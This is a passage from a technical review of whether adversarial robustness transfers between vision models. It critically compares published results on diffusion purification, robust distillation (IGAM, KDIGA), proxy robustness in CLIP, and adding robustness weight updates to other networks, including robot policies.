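Any error in the denoiser's estimate stays in the image, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and the cleaned version grew steadily with σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier to withstand the worst of these errors, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Leaving the classifier unchanged therefore gives lower certified accuracy, even with a strong denoiser.

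### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification also adds noise and removes it, but it usually classifies one cleaned picture and offers no certificate. The best-known version is DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It first mixes the possibly attacked picture $x_a$ with Gaussian noise ε:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

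Here t\* sets the amount of noise, and α(t\*) falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* grows. A diffusion model trained on clean pictures then removes the noise in many small steps, and an unchanged classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures steadily closer. Too much noise also erases the object, so t\* has to be small. In their main CIFAR-10 setting, the noise has a standard deviation about five times the largest change an 8/255 attack can make to any one pixel value.

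"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a conventional classifier whose inputs were first cleaned by a diffusion model. That was more than five points above the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture that used no extra data. On ImageNet, a single diffusion model gave two convolutional networks and a transformer robust accuracies between 41% and 44%. If these figures had held up, they would have been excellent evidence that one part can make very different classifiers robust.

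The early gains from diffusion-based cleaners did not hold up against stronger attacks. An attacker who knows about the cleaner needs gradients through all its denoising steps, which take a lot of memory, so the original evaluation used an approximation that was misleading. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) used more accurate gradients and allowed for the cleaner's randomness. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than a third, to below 50%. Another diffusion purifier lost about two thirds of its reported robustness, and DISCO, a cleaner that does not use diffusion, lost all of it. *ADBM* (2024) reports that even these stricter tests were insufficient, and puts DiffPure's robust accuracy between 42% and 49%, depending on the amount of noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the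 early gains as overestimated, and newer proposals such as *NADD* (2026) follow Lee and Kim's approach to evaluation.

Purification still improves robustness. The classifier alone has almost no robust accuracy, but with DiffPure it roughly matches Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, with clean accuracy around 90%. The name "purification" is misleading, however, because, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purifiers rarely restore the original picture and mostly smooth the attacker's changes, a weakness that defended systems may share.

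Malik and colleagues found that even random noise without a denoiser helps LLaVA when it keeps its original CLIP encoder. The noise raised captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, even when the attacker accounted for it. They warn that the benefit does not extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

### Cleaners on unfamiliar pictures

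A diffusion model learns what its training pictures look like, so it may push an unusual picture towards a familiar one. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, argue that this can make a classifier misclassify an unusual picture it would otherwise have recognised. Classifiers usually train on pictures with altered colours and angles, while diffusion models usually do not, because they are meant to generate natural-looking pictures. Nie and colleagues had themselves listed slowness and sensitivity to colour as limitations of DiffPure.

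Chen and Lu propose a cleaner called MAEP, which learns from pairs of clean and attacked pictures to turn the attacked one back into the clean one. It changes pictures much less than DiffPure does. Their figures imply a mean squared error on ImageNet of about one eighth of DiffPure's. A cleaner of this kind can learn what attacks look like without learning much about the objects in the pictures, which might make it easier to move between datasets. Chen and Lu trained one on CIFAR-10 and used it directly on ImageNet, where it outperformed diffusion purifiers trained on ImageNet.

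Chen and Lu's experiment is the most direct test of whether a cleaner works outside its own domain, and the pictures differed greatly in size and content. But the attacks were non-adaptive, meaning that they targeted the classifier without accounting for the cleaner. DISCO, which trains on the same kind of pairs, had also looked robust until Lee and Kim attacked the cleaner and classifier together. Chen and Lu's result shows that a correction learned on small pictures can disrupt non-adaptive attacks on large ones, but it does not establish robust accuracy against white-box attacks.

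Denoised smoothing avoids that problem, since its certificate remains valid on unfamiliar pictures. If the denoiser distorts them, though, the classifier's answers may vary too much to certify or may be consistently wrong. Some kinds of data may not suit generative cleaners. *OTAD* (2024) gives the example of single-cell gene measurements, where datasets are often too small to train a good generative model.

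### Reusing models of weather and lighting

A related approach reuses a model of natural variation, which takes a picture and returns the same scene under different conditions, such as snow or poor light. A training algorithm can then search for the version on which the classifier does worst and train the classifier on it, much as adversarial training does with PGD. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, studied reusing such models on new datasets and also passed pictures from other datasets through a model trained on MNIST.

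This is robustness to natural changes such as weather, not to an attacker. A robust encoder transfers stable features to a new dataset, whereas a model of snow only generates examples of the changes the new classifier has to withstand. The classifier still has to learn from those examples using its own labels.

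## Copying robustness from a teacher to a different architecture

A robust encoder or cleaner stays in the finished system, so every user has to run it. Distillation instead trains a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. The finished student contains no part of the teacher and can have a different architecture. Engineers mostly use distillation to replace a large network with a small one, but researchers can also use it to test whether robustness passes between networks that share neither weights nor architecture.

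### Why copying a teacher's outputs loses robustness

Ordinary distillation adds one term to normal training. If $f^s$ is the student, $f^t$ the teacher and L the cross-entropy loss, the student minimises

$$\lambda_{CE}\,L(f^s(x),y)+\lambda_{KL}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f^s(x),f^t(x)\right)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. Both terms look only at the unaltered training picture x. They say nothing about the pictures around it, and those are what an attacker uses.

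Suppose a student copies its teacher's output perfectly on some picture, and both networks give the correct class a lead of 1 over its nearest rival. For each unit of change to the input, the best attack reduces that lead by 10 in the teacher and by 100 in the student. A change of 0.03 then leaves the correct class 0.7 ahead in the teacher but 2 behind in the student.

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, measured how much robustness is lost between teacher and student. On CIFAR-10, their teacher was a large network trained with TRADES, which had 56.68% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. A small student with a different architecture, MobileNetV2, was trained to match the teacher's outputs and reached 92.56% clean accuracy but only 5.97% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 0.003, a teacher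 with 59.4% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.5%, slightly less than the 2.0% the same student reached when trained without a teacher.

The obvious remedy is to train the student on adversarial examples as well. Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) generates adversarial examples against the student and trains the student to assign them the same probabilities that the teacher assigns to the clean images. This works, but it takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

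The student's robustness also depends on the teacher, and a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled several robust CIFAR-10 networks into the same small student, a ResNet-18, using a later variant of ARD. The record-holding network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced one with 52.21%. Teacher size alone did not explain the difference, since student robustness varied widely among teachers of similar architecture.

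Lee and Chung trace the problem to the teacher's confidence. The record holder stays almost certain of the right answer on pictures altered to fool the student, so its probabilities add little to the plain label, and the student overfits. The student's robust accuracy on test pictures fell by more than five points between its best epoch and its last. Lee and Chung also mixed true labels into the outputs of a better teacher, and the student became less stable as the share of true labels rose. Even with the same task and data, a network can be too far ahead of another to teach it well, which counts against the strong claim.

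### Input gradient adversarial matching

Another approach copies the teacher's input gradient $J(x)=\nabla_x L$, which PGD follows. For a small change δ, the loss at x + δ is roughly L(x) + δ·J(x), so the best ℓ∞ attack with budget ε raises it by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in J. A student with the same loss and input gradient as a robust teacher should therefore resist sufficiently small attacks equally well, even if the two networks have only their input size in common.

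Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, built a method on this idea, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM). They start with a robust teacher from another task, freeze it and train a new last layer on unaltered pictures from the target task. Then they freeze the last layer too and train the student on the same pictures. The student minimises

$$L(f^s(x),y)+\lambda_{adv}L_{adv}+\lambda_{diff}\lVert J_s-J_t\rVert_2^2$$

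where $J_s$ and $J_t$ are the input gradients of student and teacher. The last term compares the two gradients for each picture, number by number. The middle term comes from a third network, the discriminator D, which receives a gradient and estimates the probability that it came from the teacher:

$$L_{adv}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log D(J_t)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1-D(J_s)\right)\right]$$

The discriminator trains to increase this quantity and the student trains to decrease it, so the student learns to produce gradients that are hard to distinguish from the teacher's. "Adversarial" in the method's name refers to this contest. Neither network receives an attacked picture while the student trains. An epoch takes 347 seconds, compared with 815 for adversarial training with a seven-step attack.

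The discriminator contributes more to the student's robustness than the number-by-number comparison does. In a test with a CIFAR-10 teacher and a CIFAR-100 student, the student had 21.7% robust accuracy with both terms, 16.0% without the comparison and 3.9% without the discriminator. As the discriminator's weight increased, the student's clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 62.4%.

IGAM has little theoretical support. Chan and colleagues prove that $L_{adv}$ reaches its minimum when $J_s=J_t$, but their proof also shows that it reaches the same minimum whenever the student's and teacher's gradients have the same distribution, even if the student attaches each gradient to the wrong picture. They connect gradients to robustness through a known upper bound on the distance from a picture to the nearest one the network classifies differently, estimated from the gradients at that picture. A higher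 upper bound allows more robustness but doesn't guarantee any.

Teacher and student may take pictures of different sizes, so IGAM first passes the target picture through a linear operation, such as resizing, cropping or padding, that gradients can easily flow back through. For a teacher trained on MNIST's greyscale digits, Chan and colleagues averaged the three colour values of each CIFAR-10 pixel and cropped the picture from 32 to 28 pixels across. Cropping makes the teacher's gradient exactly zero around the edge, which would let the discriminator identify it, so the discriminator receives only the part of each gradient inside the crop.

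### From handwritten digits to photographs

The MNIST experiment is the hardest test of portability in this line of work because the teacher and student differ in almost every way. The teacher is a network with two convolutional layers trained to recognise digits, while the student is a much larger and deeper Wide-ResNet that has to recognise animals and vehicles.

With a new last layer, the teacher reached 33.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.12% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The student that copied its gradients reached 93.6% clean and 43.5% robust accuracy. The same large network reached 87.3% clean and 45.9% robust accuracy after adversarial training. Taken at face value, the transfer closed 95% of the gap in robust accuracy and gave clean accuracy six points higher than adversarial training did.

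The teacher had practically no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the student cannot have copied its 43.5% robust accuracy from the teacher. At most, the student received some general property of the teacher's gradients and combined it with features it learned itself. Chan and colleagues' conclusion that robustness can transfer across tasks and architectures is therefore hard to accept as stated.

On CIFAR-100, similarity between the teacher's and student's datasets seemed to matter more when the attack was stronger. Under five-step PGD, the student of the MNIST teacher had 33.09% robust accuracy and the student of a CIFAR-10 teacher had 29.59%. Under 20-step PGD, the MNIST teacher's student had 17.67% and the CIFAR-10 teacher's student had 21.74%, compared with 23.5% for adversarial training.

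### Longer attacks

Adding steps to an attack should stop lowering a model's accuracy once the attack has found most of the adversarial examples it can find. If accuracy is still dropping when the test ends, the last figure probably overstates the model's robustness.

In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, an overlapping group (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) also trains a classifier to fool a discriminator with its input gradients, but without a teacher. Their method, JARN, passes the gradient through a small adaptor layer, and the discriminator tries to tell the result from a real training picture. They reasoned that because robust networks tend to have gradients that look like the picture, a network forced to have such gradients might become robust. The paper also includes a network trained simply on pictures with random noise added.

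The table combines CIFAR-10 results from the IGAM and JARN papers, all at 8/255. The one-step attack is FGSM and the others are PGD.

| Training | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, no teacher | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.5% | – | – | 94.0% |
| JARN, no teacher | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% | – | – | 93.9% |
| IGAM, MNIST teacher | 67.8% | 63.6% | 56.9% | 43.5% | – | – | 93.6% |
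| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet teacher, learned enlargement | 65.0% | 58.8% | 44.5% | 32.4% | 22.4% | 18.7% | 93.2% |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet teacher, random padding | 35.8% | 43.9% | 40.1% | 38.6% | 37.8% | 37.6% | 88.3% |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet teacher, ordinary enlargement | 54.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 45.1% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 87.3% |

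Three students had a teacher trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They differed in how Chan and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 pictures to the teacher's larger input. One used an enlargement filter learned along with the teacher's last layer, and its accuracy fell from 44.5% under a ten-step attack to 18.7% under a 100-step attack.

The student of the MNIST teacher resembles that network. Its clean accuracy is above 93%, and its one-step accuracy is about the same as that of a network trained on random noise. Between 10 and 20 steps, its accuracy fell another 13 points, compared with 1.4 points for the adversarially trained network. The published test stops while the student's accuracy is still falling, so 43.5% is not a settled figure.

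FGSM reduced the accuracy of the student trained with random padding to 35.8%, which is lower than 100 steps of PGD reduced it. The student's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 35.8%. Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack beating an iterative one among the warning signs of gradient masking.

The result for the student trained with ordinary enlargement looks much more reliable. Its accuracy fell only half a point between 50 and 100 steps, to 43.0%, which closes 95% of the gap. Retraining only the teacher's last layer gave 22.5%, which closes half of it. However, this teacher and student were Wide-ResNets of the same design, and both learned from photographs, so IGAM's most believable result is weak evidence about transfer between architectures. Its best-known result across architectures is one of those that had not settled.

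Croce and Hein retrained JARN from the published code and measured a robust accuracy of 0.26% under AutoAttack, compared with the reported 15.5%. Most of that drop did not require AutoAttack, since ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts lowered the network's accuracy to 1.9%. Croce and Hein's evaluation lists the network as "Chan et al., 2020", which their reference list confirms is JARN and not IGAM.

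In the JARN paper, Chan and colleagues had argued that the network's robustness did not come from gradient masking. As evidence, they attacked it with adversarial examples made for an adversarially trained network. JARN classified 76.7% of those correctly, compared with 15.5% of the examples made directly against it, so its own gradients were clearly more useful to an attacker than the other network's. That check detects gradients that are completely useless, whereas JARN's still led to adversarial examples when the attack used more steps and more starting points.

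The IGAM paper predates AutoAttack and does not report a test against it, and Croce and Hein did not evaluate IGAM. IGAM may not collapse as JARN did, because it copies gradients from a network that is robust on its own task. But after JARN's collapse, there is no reason to trust IGAM's MNIST result without a stronger test.

### Aligning gradients on the same task

Shao and colleagues simplified the approach and asked a narrower question. Their teachers already perform the target task, so only the architecture changes. Their method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), adds a single term to ordinary distillation:

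$$\lambda_{IGA}\left\lVert\nabla_x L(f^s(x),y)-\nabla_x L(f^t(x),y)\right\rVert_2$$

It has no discriminator and does not need adversarial examples, although it can be combined with ARD.

Shao and colleagues support it with two propositions. Proposition 1 states that if no change up to size δ alters the teacher's answer, then none alters the student's. The proof assumes that the student is perfect, meaning that the whole training loss is zero on every example, and that both networks are linear throughout the region in which the teacher's answer stays the same. Zero loss makes the student's outputs equal the teacher's at x. It also makes the gradients of the loss equal, from which they infer that the gradients of every class score are equal. Two linear functions with the same value and slope at x are equal throughout the region, so the student's answer stays the same there too.

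The inference about class scores has two gaps. Let $p_i$ be the probability of class i, which is the same for both networks, and let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the teacher's and the student's gradient for that class's score. Equal loss gradients give only

$$(p_y-1)\,\Delta_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\Delta_i=0$$

A cross-entropy loss of exactly zero requires $p_y=1$ and every other probability to be zero. The equation then holds for any gradients, so a student that is perfect in the paper's sense might have gradients very different from the teacher's. If the probabilities are less extreme, the argument works for two classes, because the equation then forces the gap between the two scores to change at the same rate in both networks. With three or more classes, the errors can cancel, since the student's score for one wrong class might rise faster than the teacher's while another rises more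 slowly. The proposition is best read as a description of KDIGA's aim.

Proposition 2 needs no such assumptions. It uses a measure of how far a network's loss departs from a straight line near a picture:

$$\gamma=\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\delta}\left|L(f(x+\epsilon),y)-L(f(x),y)-\epsilon^{T}\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\right|$$

Writing the attacked loss of each network as its straight-line estimate plus an error of at most γ, and subtracting one from the other, gives

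$$\left|L(f^s(x+\epsilon),y)-L(f^t(x+\epsilon),y)\right|\le\gamma^s+\gamma^t+L(f^s(x),y)+L(f^t(x),y)+\delta\left\lVert\nabla_x L(f^s(x),y)-\nabla_x L(f^t(x),y)\right\rVert$$

The student therefore behaves like the teacher under attack if both have nearly linear loss surfaces, low loss on the clean picture and similar gradients. The right norm for the last term depends on how the attack is bounded. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of absolute differences between the gradients, which for a CIFAR-10 picture can be up to 55 times the ℓ2 distance that KDIGA minimises.

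In the group's CIFAR-10 measurements, the term that matters most is the student's departure from a straight line. At 8/255, it was 21.7 after ordinary training, 10.3 after ordinary distillation and 4.9 after KDIGA. The gradient term for the KDIGA student is about 0.02 with the ℓ2 distance and at most 1.0 with the correct distance. The bound is therefore more than 4.9, which is too high to guarantee anything useful, since pure guessing gives a loss of only 2.3. Still, from these figures, KDIGA seems to help largely by making the student's loss surface straighter.

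On CIFAR-10, KDIGA moderately improved MobileNetV2's robustness, raising its PGD accuracy at 8/255 from 5.97% to 17.81%, with clean accuracy at 93.03%. Shao and colleagues describe this as comparable to ARD, which reached 20.73%. That is fair at 8/255, but at 4/255 KDIGA reached 30.16% and ARD 49.49%. The best combination of the two methods reached 27.50%, less than half of the teacher's 56.68%. Shao and colleagues did not adversarially train a MobileNetV2 without a teacher, so we don't know how close the students came to the robustness that such training would give.

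### Convolutional networks and transformers

The ImageNet experiments involve a larger change of architecture. A convolutional network such as a ResNet slides small filters across the picture, while a vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and can combine information from all of them, starting in the first layer.

Shao and colleagues tested transfer in both directions on 1,000 test pictures. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.003, which is about three quarters of one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale. "Outputs only" means ordinary distillation, and the other rows with a teacher use KDIGA.

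| Teacher | Student | Student's clean accuracy | Teacher, PGD | Student, PGD | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet18 | 68.7% | – | 2.0% | – | 0.4% |
| None | ViT-S | 77.6% | – | 24.6% | – | 6.0% |
| Robust ResNet50, outputs only | ResNet18 | 66.3% | 59.4% | 1.5% | 42.5% | – |
| Robust ResNet50 | ResNet18 | 54.2% | 59.4% | 37.5% | 42.5% | 31.9% |
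| Robust ResNet50 | ViT-S, already trained | 77.7% | 59.4% | 50.4% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Conventional ViT-S, outputs only | ResNet18 | 69.0% | 24.6% | 2.9% | 6.0% | – |
| Conventional ViT-S | ResNet18 | 60.0% | 24.6% | 32.7% | 6.0% | 25.0% |
| Conventional ViT-L | ResNet18 | 65.9% | 23.4% | 28.6% | 8.5% | 19.1% |

Unlike JARN's, these gains survive AutoAttack. The transformer that learned from a robust convolutional network is the most striking case. Its robust accuracy rose from 6.0% to 32.6% with no loss of clean accuracy. (The paper's text makes the gain look larger by comparing 32.6% with 0.4%, which is the ResNet18 figure.)

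But the perturbation budget is very small, and the gains shrink quickly as it grows. At 0.01, still below the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, the robust teacher kept 30.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, the ResNet18 student 3.9% and the transformer student 1.1%. The transformer student's accuracy was 11.1% under PGD at the same budget, ten times its AutoAttack figure.

Students closer to the teacher in design did no better. At 0.003, a ResNet50 student with the same architecture as the teacher had 42.2% PGD accuracy, compared with 42.7% for the smaller ResNet34 and 44.7% for the larger ResNet101. Only the much smaller ResNet18 did clearly worse. Within this family, the student's capacity seems to matter more than its resemblance to the teacher, which gives some support to the idea that architecture is not a barrier. All these students had the same task and training images as the teacher, so the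 result doesn't show whether domain similarity matters.

### Teachers with little robustness of their own

The results with a conventional ViT-S teacher complicate the idea that KDIGA transfers robustness. Without adversarial training, this teacher had 6.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while its ResNet18 student had 25.0%. Shao and colleagues present this as a strength of the method, since a student can end up more robust than its teacher. But a student cannot copy robust accuracy that its teacher lacks, so at least part of the gain must come from something else.

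Comparing the two kinds of teacher gives a rough estimate of how large that part is. At an attack strength of 0.003, the robust ResNet50 raised the ResNet18's AutoAttack accuracy by 31.5 points over ordinary training, and the conventional ViT-S raised it by 24.6 points, or 78% as much. At 0.005 the gains were 19.1 and 10.1 points, or 53% as much, and at 0.01 they were 3.9 and 0.7 points, or 18%. The robust teacher's relative advantage was therefore small against the weakest attacks and large against stronger ones, although at 0.01 the student had little robustness left with either teacher.

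Smoothing is the most likely explanation for what the two teachers have in common. Training a network to match any reasonably gentle gradient prevents its loss from changing steeply around the training images. This explanation fits the straighter loss surfaces that Shao and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. It also fits the IGAM experiment, in which the student of an MNIST teacher appeared to gain robustness on photographs, although the teacher had none there.

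Two results suggest that smoothing does not explain everything. First, conventional transformers already resist extremely small changes better than ResNets do. At a budget of 0.001, the ViT-S had 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and an ordinary ResNet18 had 14.3%, so this teacher did have some stability to pass on. Its student reached 47.2% at the same budget. Second, smoothing in its simplest form fails. The JARN paper tested a penalty on the size of the gradient, known as double backpropagation, and the resulting CIFAR-10 network had 0.05% accuracy under five-step PGD. The gradient's direction, or its pattern across the image, must therefore matter as well as its size.

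Repeating KDIGA with a conventionally trained ResNet50 as the teacher would settle this, because only the teacher's robustness would change. Shao and colleagues did not report this experiment.

Their most extreme case, a transformer called DeiT-S, is poor evidence in either direction because its figures may contain an error. As the teacher, DeiT-S had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.003, and its student had 23.7%. But at 0.001, DeiT-S had 0.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 48.9% under PGD, while the other conventional transformers scored less than ten points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

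### Proxy robustness between vision-language models

Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, use teachers with no adversarial training. They found that one version of CLIP correctly classified most adversarial examples made for another version with a different image encoder, and they call this proxy adversarial robustness. At a budget of 1/255, for instance, ViT-B/32 lost at most 20 points of accuracy on several datasets when the examples came from other CLIP models.

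This report calls that low attack transfer, not robustness. When the group attacked the same ViT-B/32 directly with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, the model's average accuracy was 1.74%. The property that Fu and colleagues call effortlessly transferable is therefore a relation between two models, neither of which needs to be robust.

The method generates adversarial examples against the target model and uses a frozen proxy model to label them. The proxy usually still recognises the object. The method then trains the target to give the proxy's answers. This alone damages the target's accuracy on other datasets, so training begins with a gentle warm-up phase and later repeatedly pulls the weights back towards those the warm-up produced.

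The group fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, with a different CLIP model as the proxy, and tested it on that dataset and 15 others against attacks of size 1/255. They compared the results with those of TeCoA, an earlier method that trains CLIP's encoder on class names, and PMG, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | APGD attacks from AutoAttack |
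|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.88% | 17.38% | 1.74% |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | – |
| PMG | 55.18% | 29.95% | 5.58% |
| Proxy method | 57.75% | 35.16% | 11.43% |

The target did gain real robustness, though much less than one would infer from the PGD column, and the gain depended on training with adversarial examples. When Fu and colleagues distilled the proxy into the target using only clean pictures, PGD accuracy dropped to 11.72%, below that of the original CLIP. The method is therefore a form of adversarial training in which another model supplies the labels. Better labels may explain its advantage over TeCoA and PMG, but supplying them is not the same as transferring the proxy's robustness.

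Fu and colleagues also report an adaptive attack that uses the gradients of both the target and the proxy. The target's accuracy was 42.48% under this attack, higher than the 35.16% under the standard attack. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the adaptive attack was badly chosen. The proxy plays no part once training ends, so using its gradients only weakens the attack on the target.

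Making the proxy itself robust did not consistently help the target. When the group first fine-tuned the proxy adversarially on Tiny-ImageNet, the target's robust accuracy on that dataset rose from 31.30% to 51.88%, but it dropped sharply on several other datasets, which they attribute to overfitting to Tiny-ImageNet. The proxy's ability to recognise a wide range of objects seems to have mattered more for teaching the target than its own resistance to attacks.

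Ordinary classifiers do not show the same effect. Adversarial examples made for a small ResNet cut the accuracy of six other networks from 84–93% to 6–15%, so none of them could have served as a proxy. Fu and colleagues suspect that training on pictures and captions together makes CLIP models differ more from one another than classifiers trained on a fixed set of labels, but they did not test this. Lee and Chung found nearly the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, where the best teachers were those that the student's adversarial examples still affected. The two experiments are too different to show which rule is more general. Lee and Chung trained small classifiers with robust teachers, while Fu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned large models that already recognised most of the objects.

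## Adding a robustness update to another network's weights

Distillation still requires someone to train the student. A cheaper method involves no training on the target at all. Adversarial training moves a network from its old weights θ to new weights $\theta^R$, and the difference between them records everything the training changed. If a second network has the same architecture and weights $\theta_T$, anyone can add that difference to it:

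$$\Delta=\theta^R-\theta,\qquad \theta_T'=\theta_T+\Delta$$

Adding the update requires no images from the target task and does not change the network's speed. If this works, robustness is literally portable, because the owner of one network can send it to the owner of another as a file of numbers.

The method is a form of task arithmetic, in which researchers add and subtract task vectors, the weight changes made by ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a task vector to a different network might not do anything useful, because the effect of a weight depends on all the others. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) points out that task arithmetic usually assumes all the networks started from the same weights.

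### Robust weight signatures

Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, tested whether an update learned on one dataset works on another. They studied natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and explicitly excluded adversarial attacks. Starting from the same ImageNet weights $\theta_0$, they trained one network on clean images and another on images with a single type of corruption. They then took the second network's change, $v_c=\theta_c-\theta_0$, and removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the first network's change. They call the remainder a robust weight signature. Subtracting one trained network's weights from the other's had not given effective signatures. They kept only the first five layers, where the signatures were largest.

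The table shows accuracy on corrupted pictures, averaged over 19 corruptions, for one architecture (VGG-16).

| Signature added | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 network | Tiny-ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.44% | 36.76% | 23.58% |
| From CIFAR-10 | 84.76% | 55.65% | 32.23% |
| From CIFAR-100 | 83.01% | 58.62% | 33.17% |
| From Tiny-ImageNet | 71.43% | 44.94% | 44.25% |

Signatures moved between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gave about 90% of the gain from the target's own signatures. Between either CIFAR dataset and Tiny-ImageNet, that share was 31% to 46%. The gain therefore depended heavily on domain similarity, which is evidence against the strong claim, at least for corruptions. These figures are for the best case, in which the user knows which corruption is present and adds the matching signature.

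The directions of the signatures followed the same pattern. The cosine between two signatures is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the same corruption, signatures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had cosines between 0.5 and about 0.8, and those from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet had cosines between 0.3 and about 0.5. Signatures for different corruptions mostly had cosines between 0.1 and 0.2.

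Cai and colleagues also found that the signatures appeared reliably only when both networks started from an already trained network. Starting both from the same random weights was not enough, probably because training from scratch takes so long that the two networks end up far apart.

### Merging networks that resist different attacks

Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, applied similar arithmetic to adversarial robustness, but kept the dataset fixed and changed the attack. They adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks. They then fine-tuned one copy for ten epochs against ℓ2 attacks and another against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes to a picture. Finally, they mixed the weights, for example as

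$$w\,\theta_\infty+(1-w)\,\theta_{\infty\to1}$$

Mixing a fraction w of the original network's weights with a fraction 1 − w of the fine-tuned network's weights is the same as adding a fraction 1 − w of the fine-tuning update to the original network. As w fell from 1 to 0, the mixture gradually lost ℓ∞ robustness and gained ℓ1 robustness, so a user could choose the balance without further training. The best mixture withstood all three kinds of attack on 42.0% of the pictures, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three at once.

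Some mixtures were more robust than the specialists they came from. On CIFAR-10, the highest ℓ∞ robustness came from mixing a tenth of the ℓ2 network into the ℓ∞ network. On ImageNet, it came from setting w above 1, which subtracts some of the ℓ2 update. Robustness thus changes smoothly, though not always in the expected direction, as the weights vary near those of an already robust network. Croce and colleagues started every mixture from a robust network because brief fine-tuning from a conventional one worked poorly. Their experiments do not show whether an update can make a non-robust network robust.

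### Robot policies

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) tried this with vision-language-action policies, which are networks that take camera pictures and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Their main policy, OpenVLA-OFT, has a separately fine-tuned version for each suite and receives pictures from two cameras, one on the robot's wrist. They took robustness updates from the Spatial and Object versions and added them to the Goal and Long versions, changing only the visual encoder.

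The attack and the source defence come from Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their attacker places a square patch in the camera's view, covering about 5% of the picture, and may give its pixels any colours. The attack, EDPA, chooses colours that push the encoder's features as far as possible from those of the unpatched picture and disturb their match with the instruction. The defence fine-tunes the encoder E to minimise

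$$\tfrac12\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert_2^2+\tfrac12\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert_2^2$$

where $E_0$ is the original encoder, v a picture and v⊕δ the same picture with a patch. Much like FARE, it teaches the encoder to give patched pictures their original clean features. It never uses the correct movements, so the update depends on what the source suite looks like but not on how to perform its tasks.

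Each number in the table is the percentage of 500 attempts in which the robot completed its task. Patches covered part of both cameras' views. "Fixed" patches were made for the undefended target policy, and "adaptive" ones for the policy under test.

| Update added to the target | Goal, clean | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, clean | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
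| None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Object | 92.8% | 80.0% | – | 92.6% | 60.6% | – |
| Average of both | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Average, rescaled | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Target's own adversarial training | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

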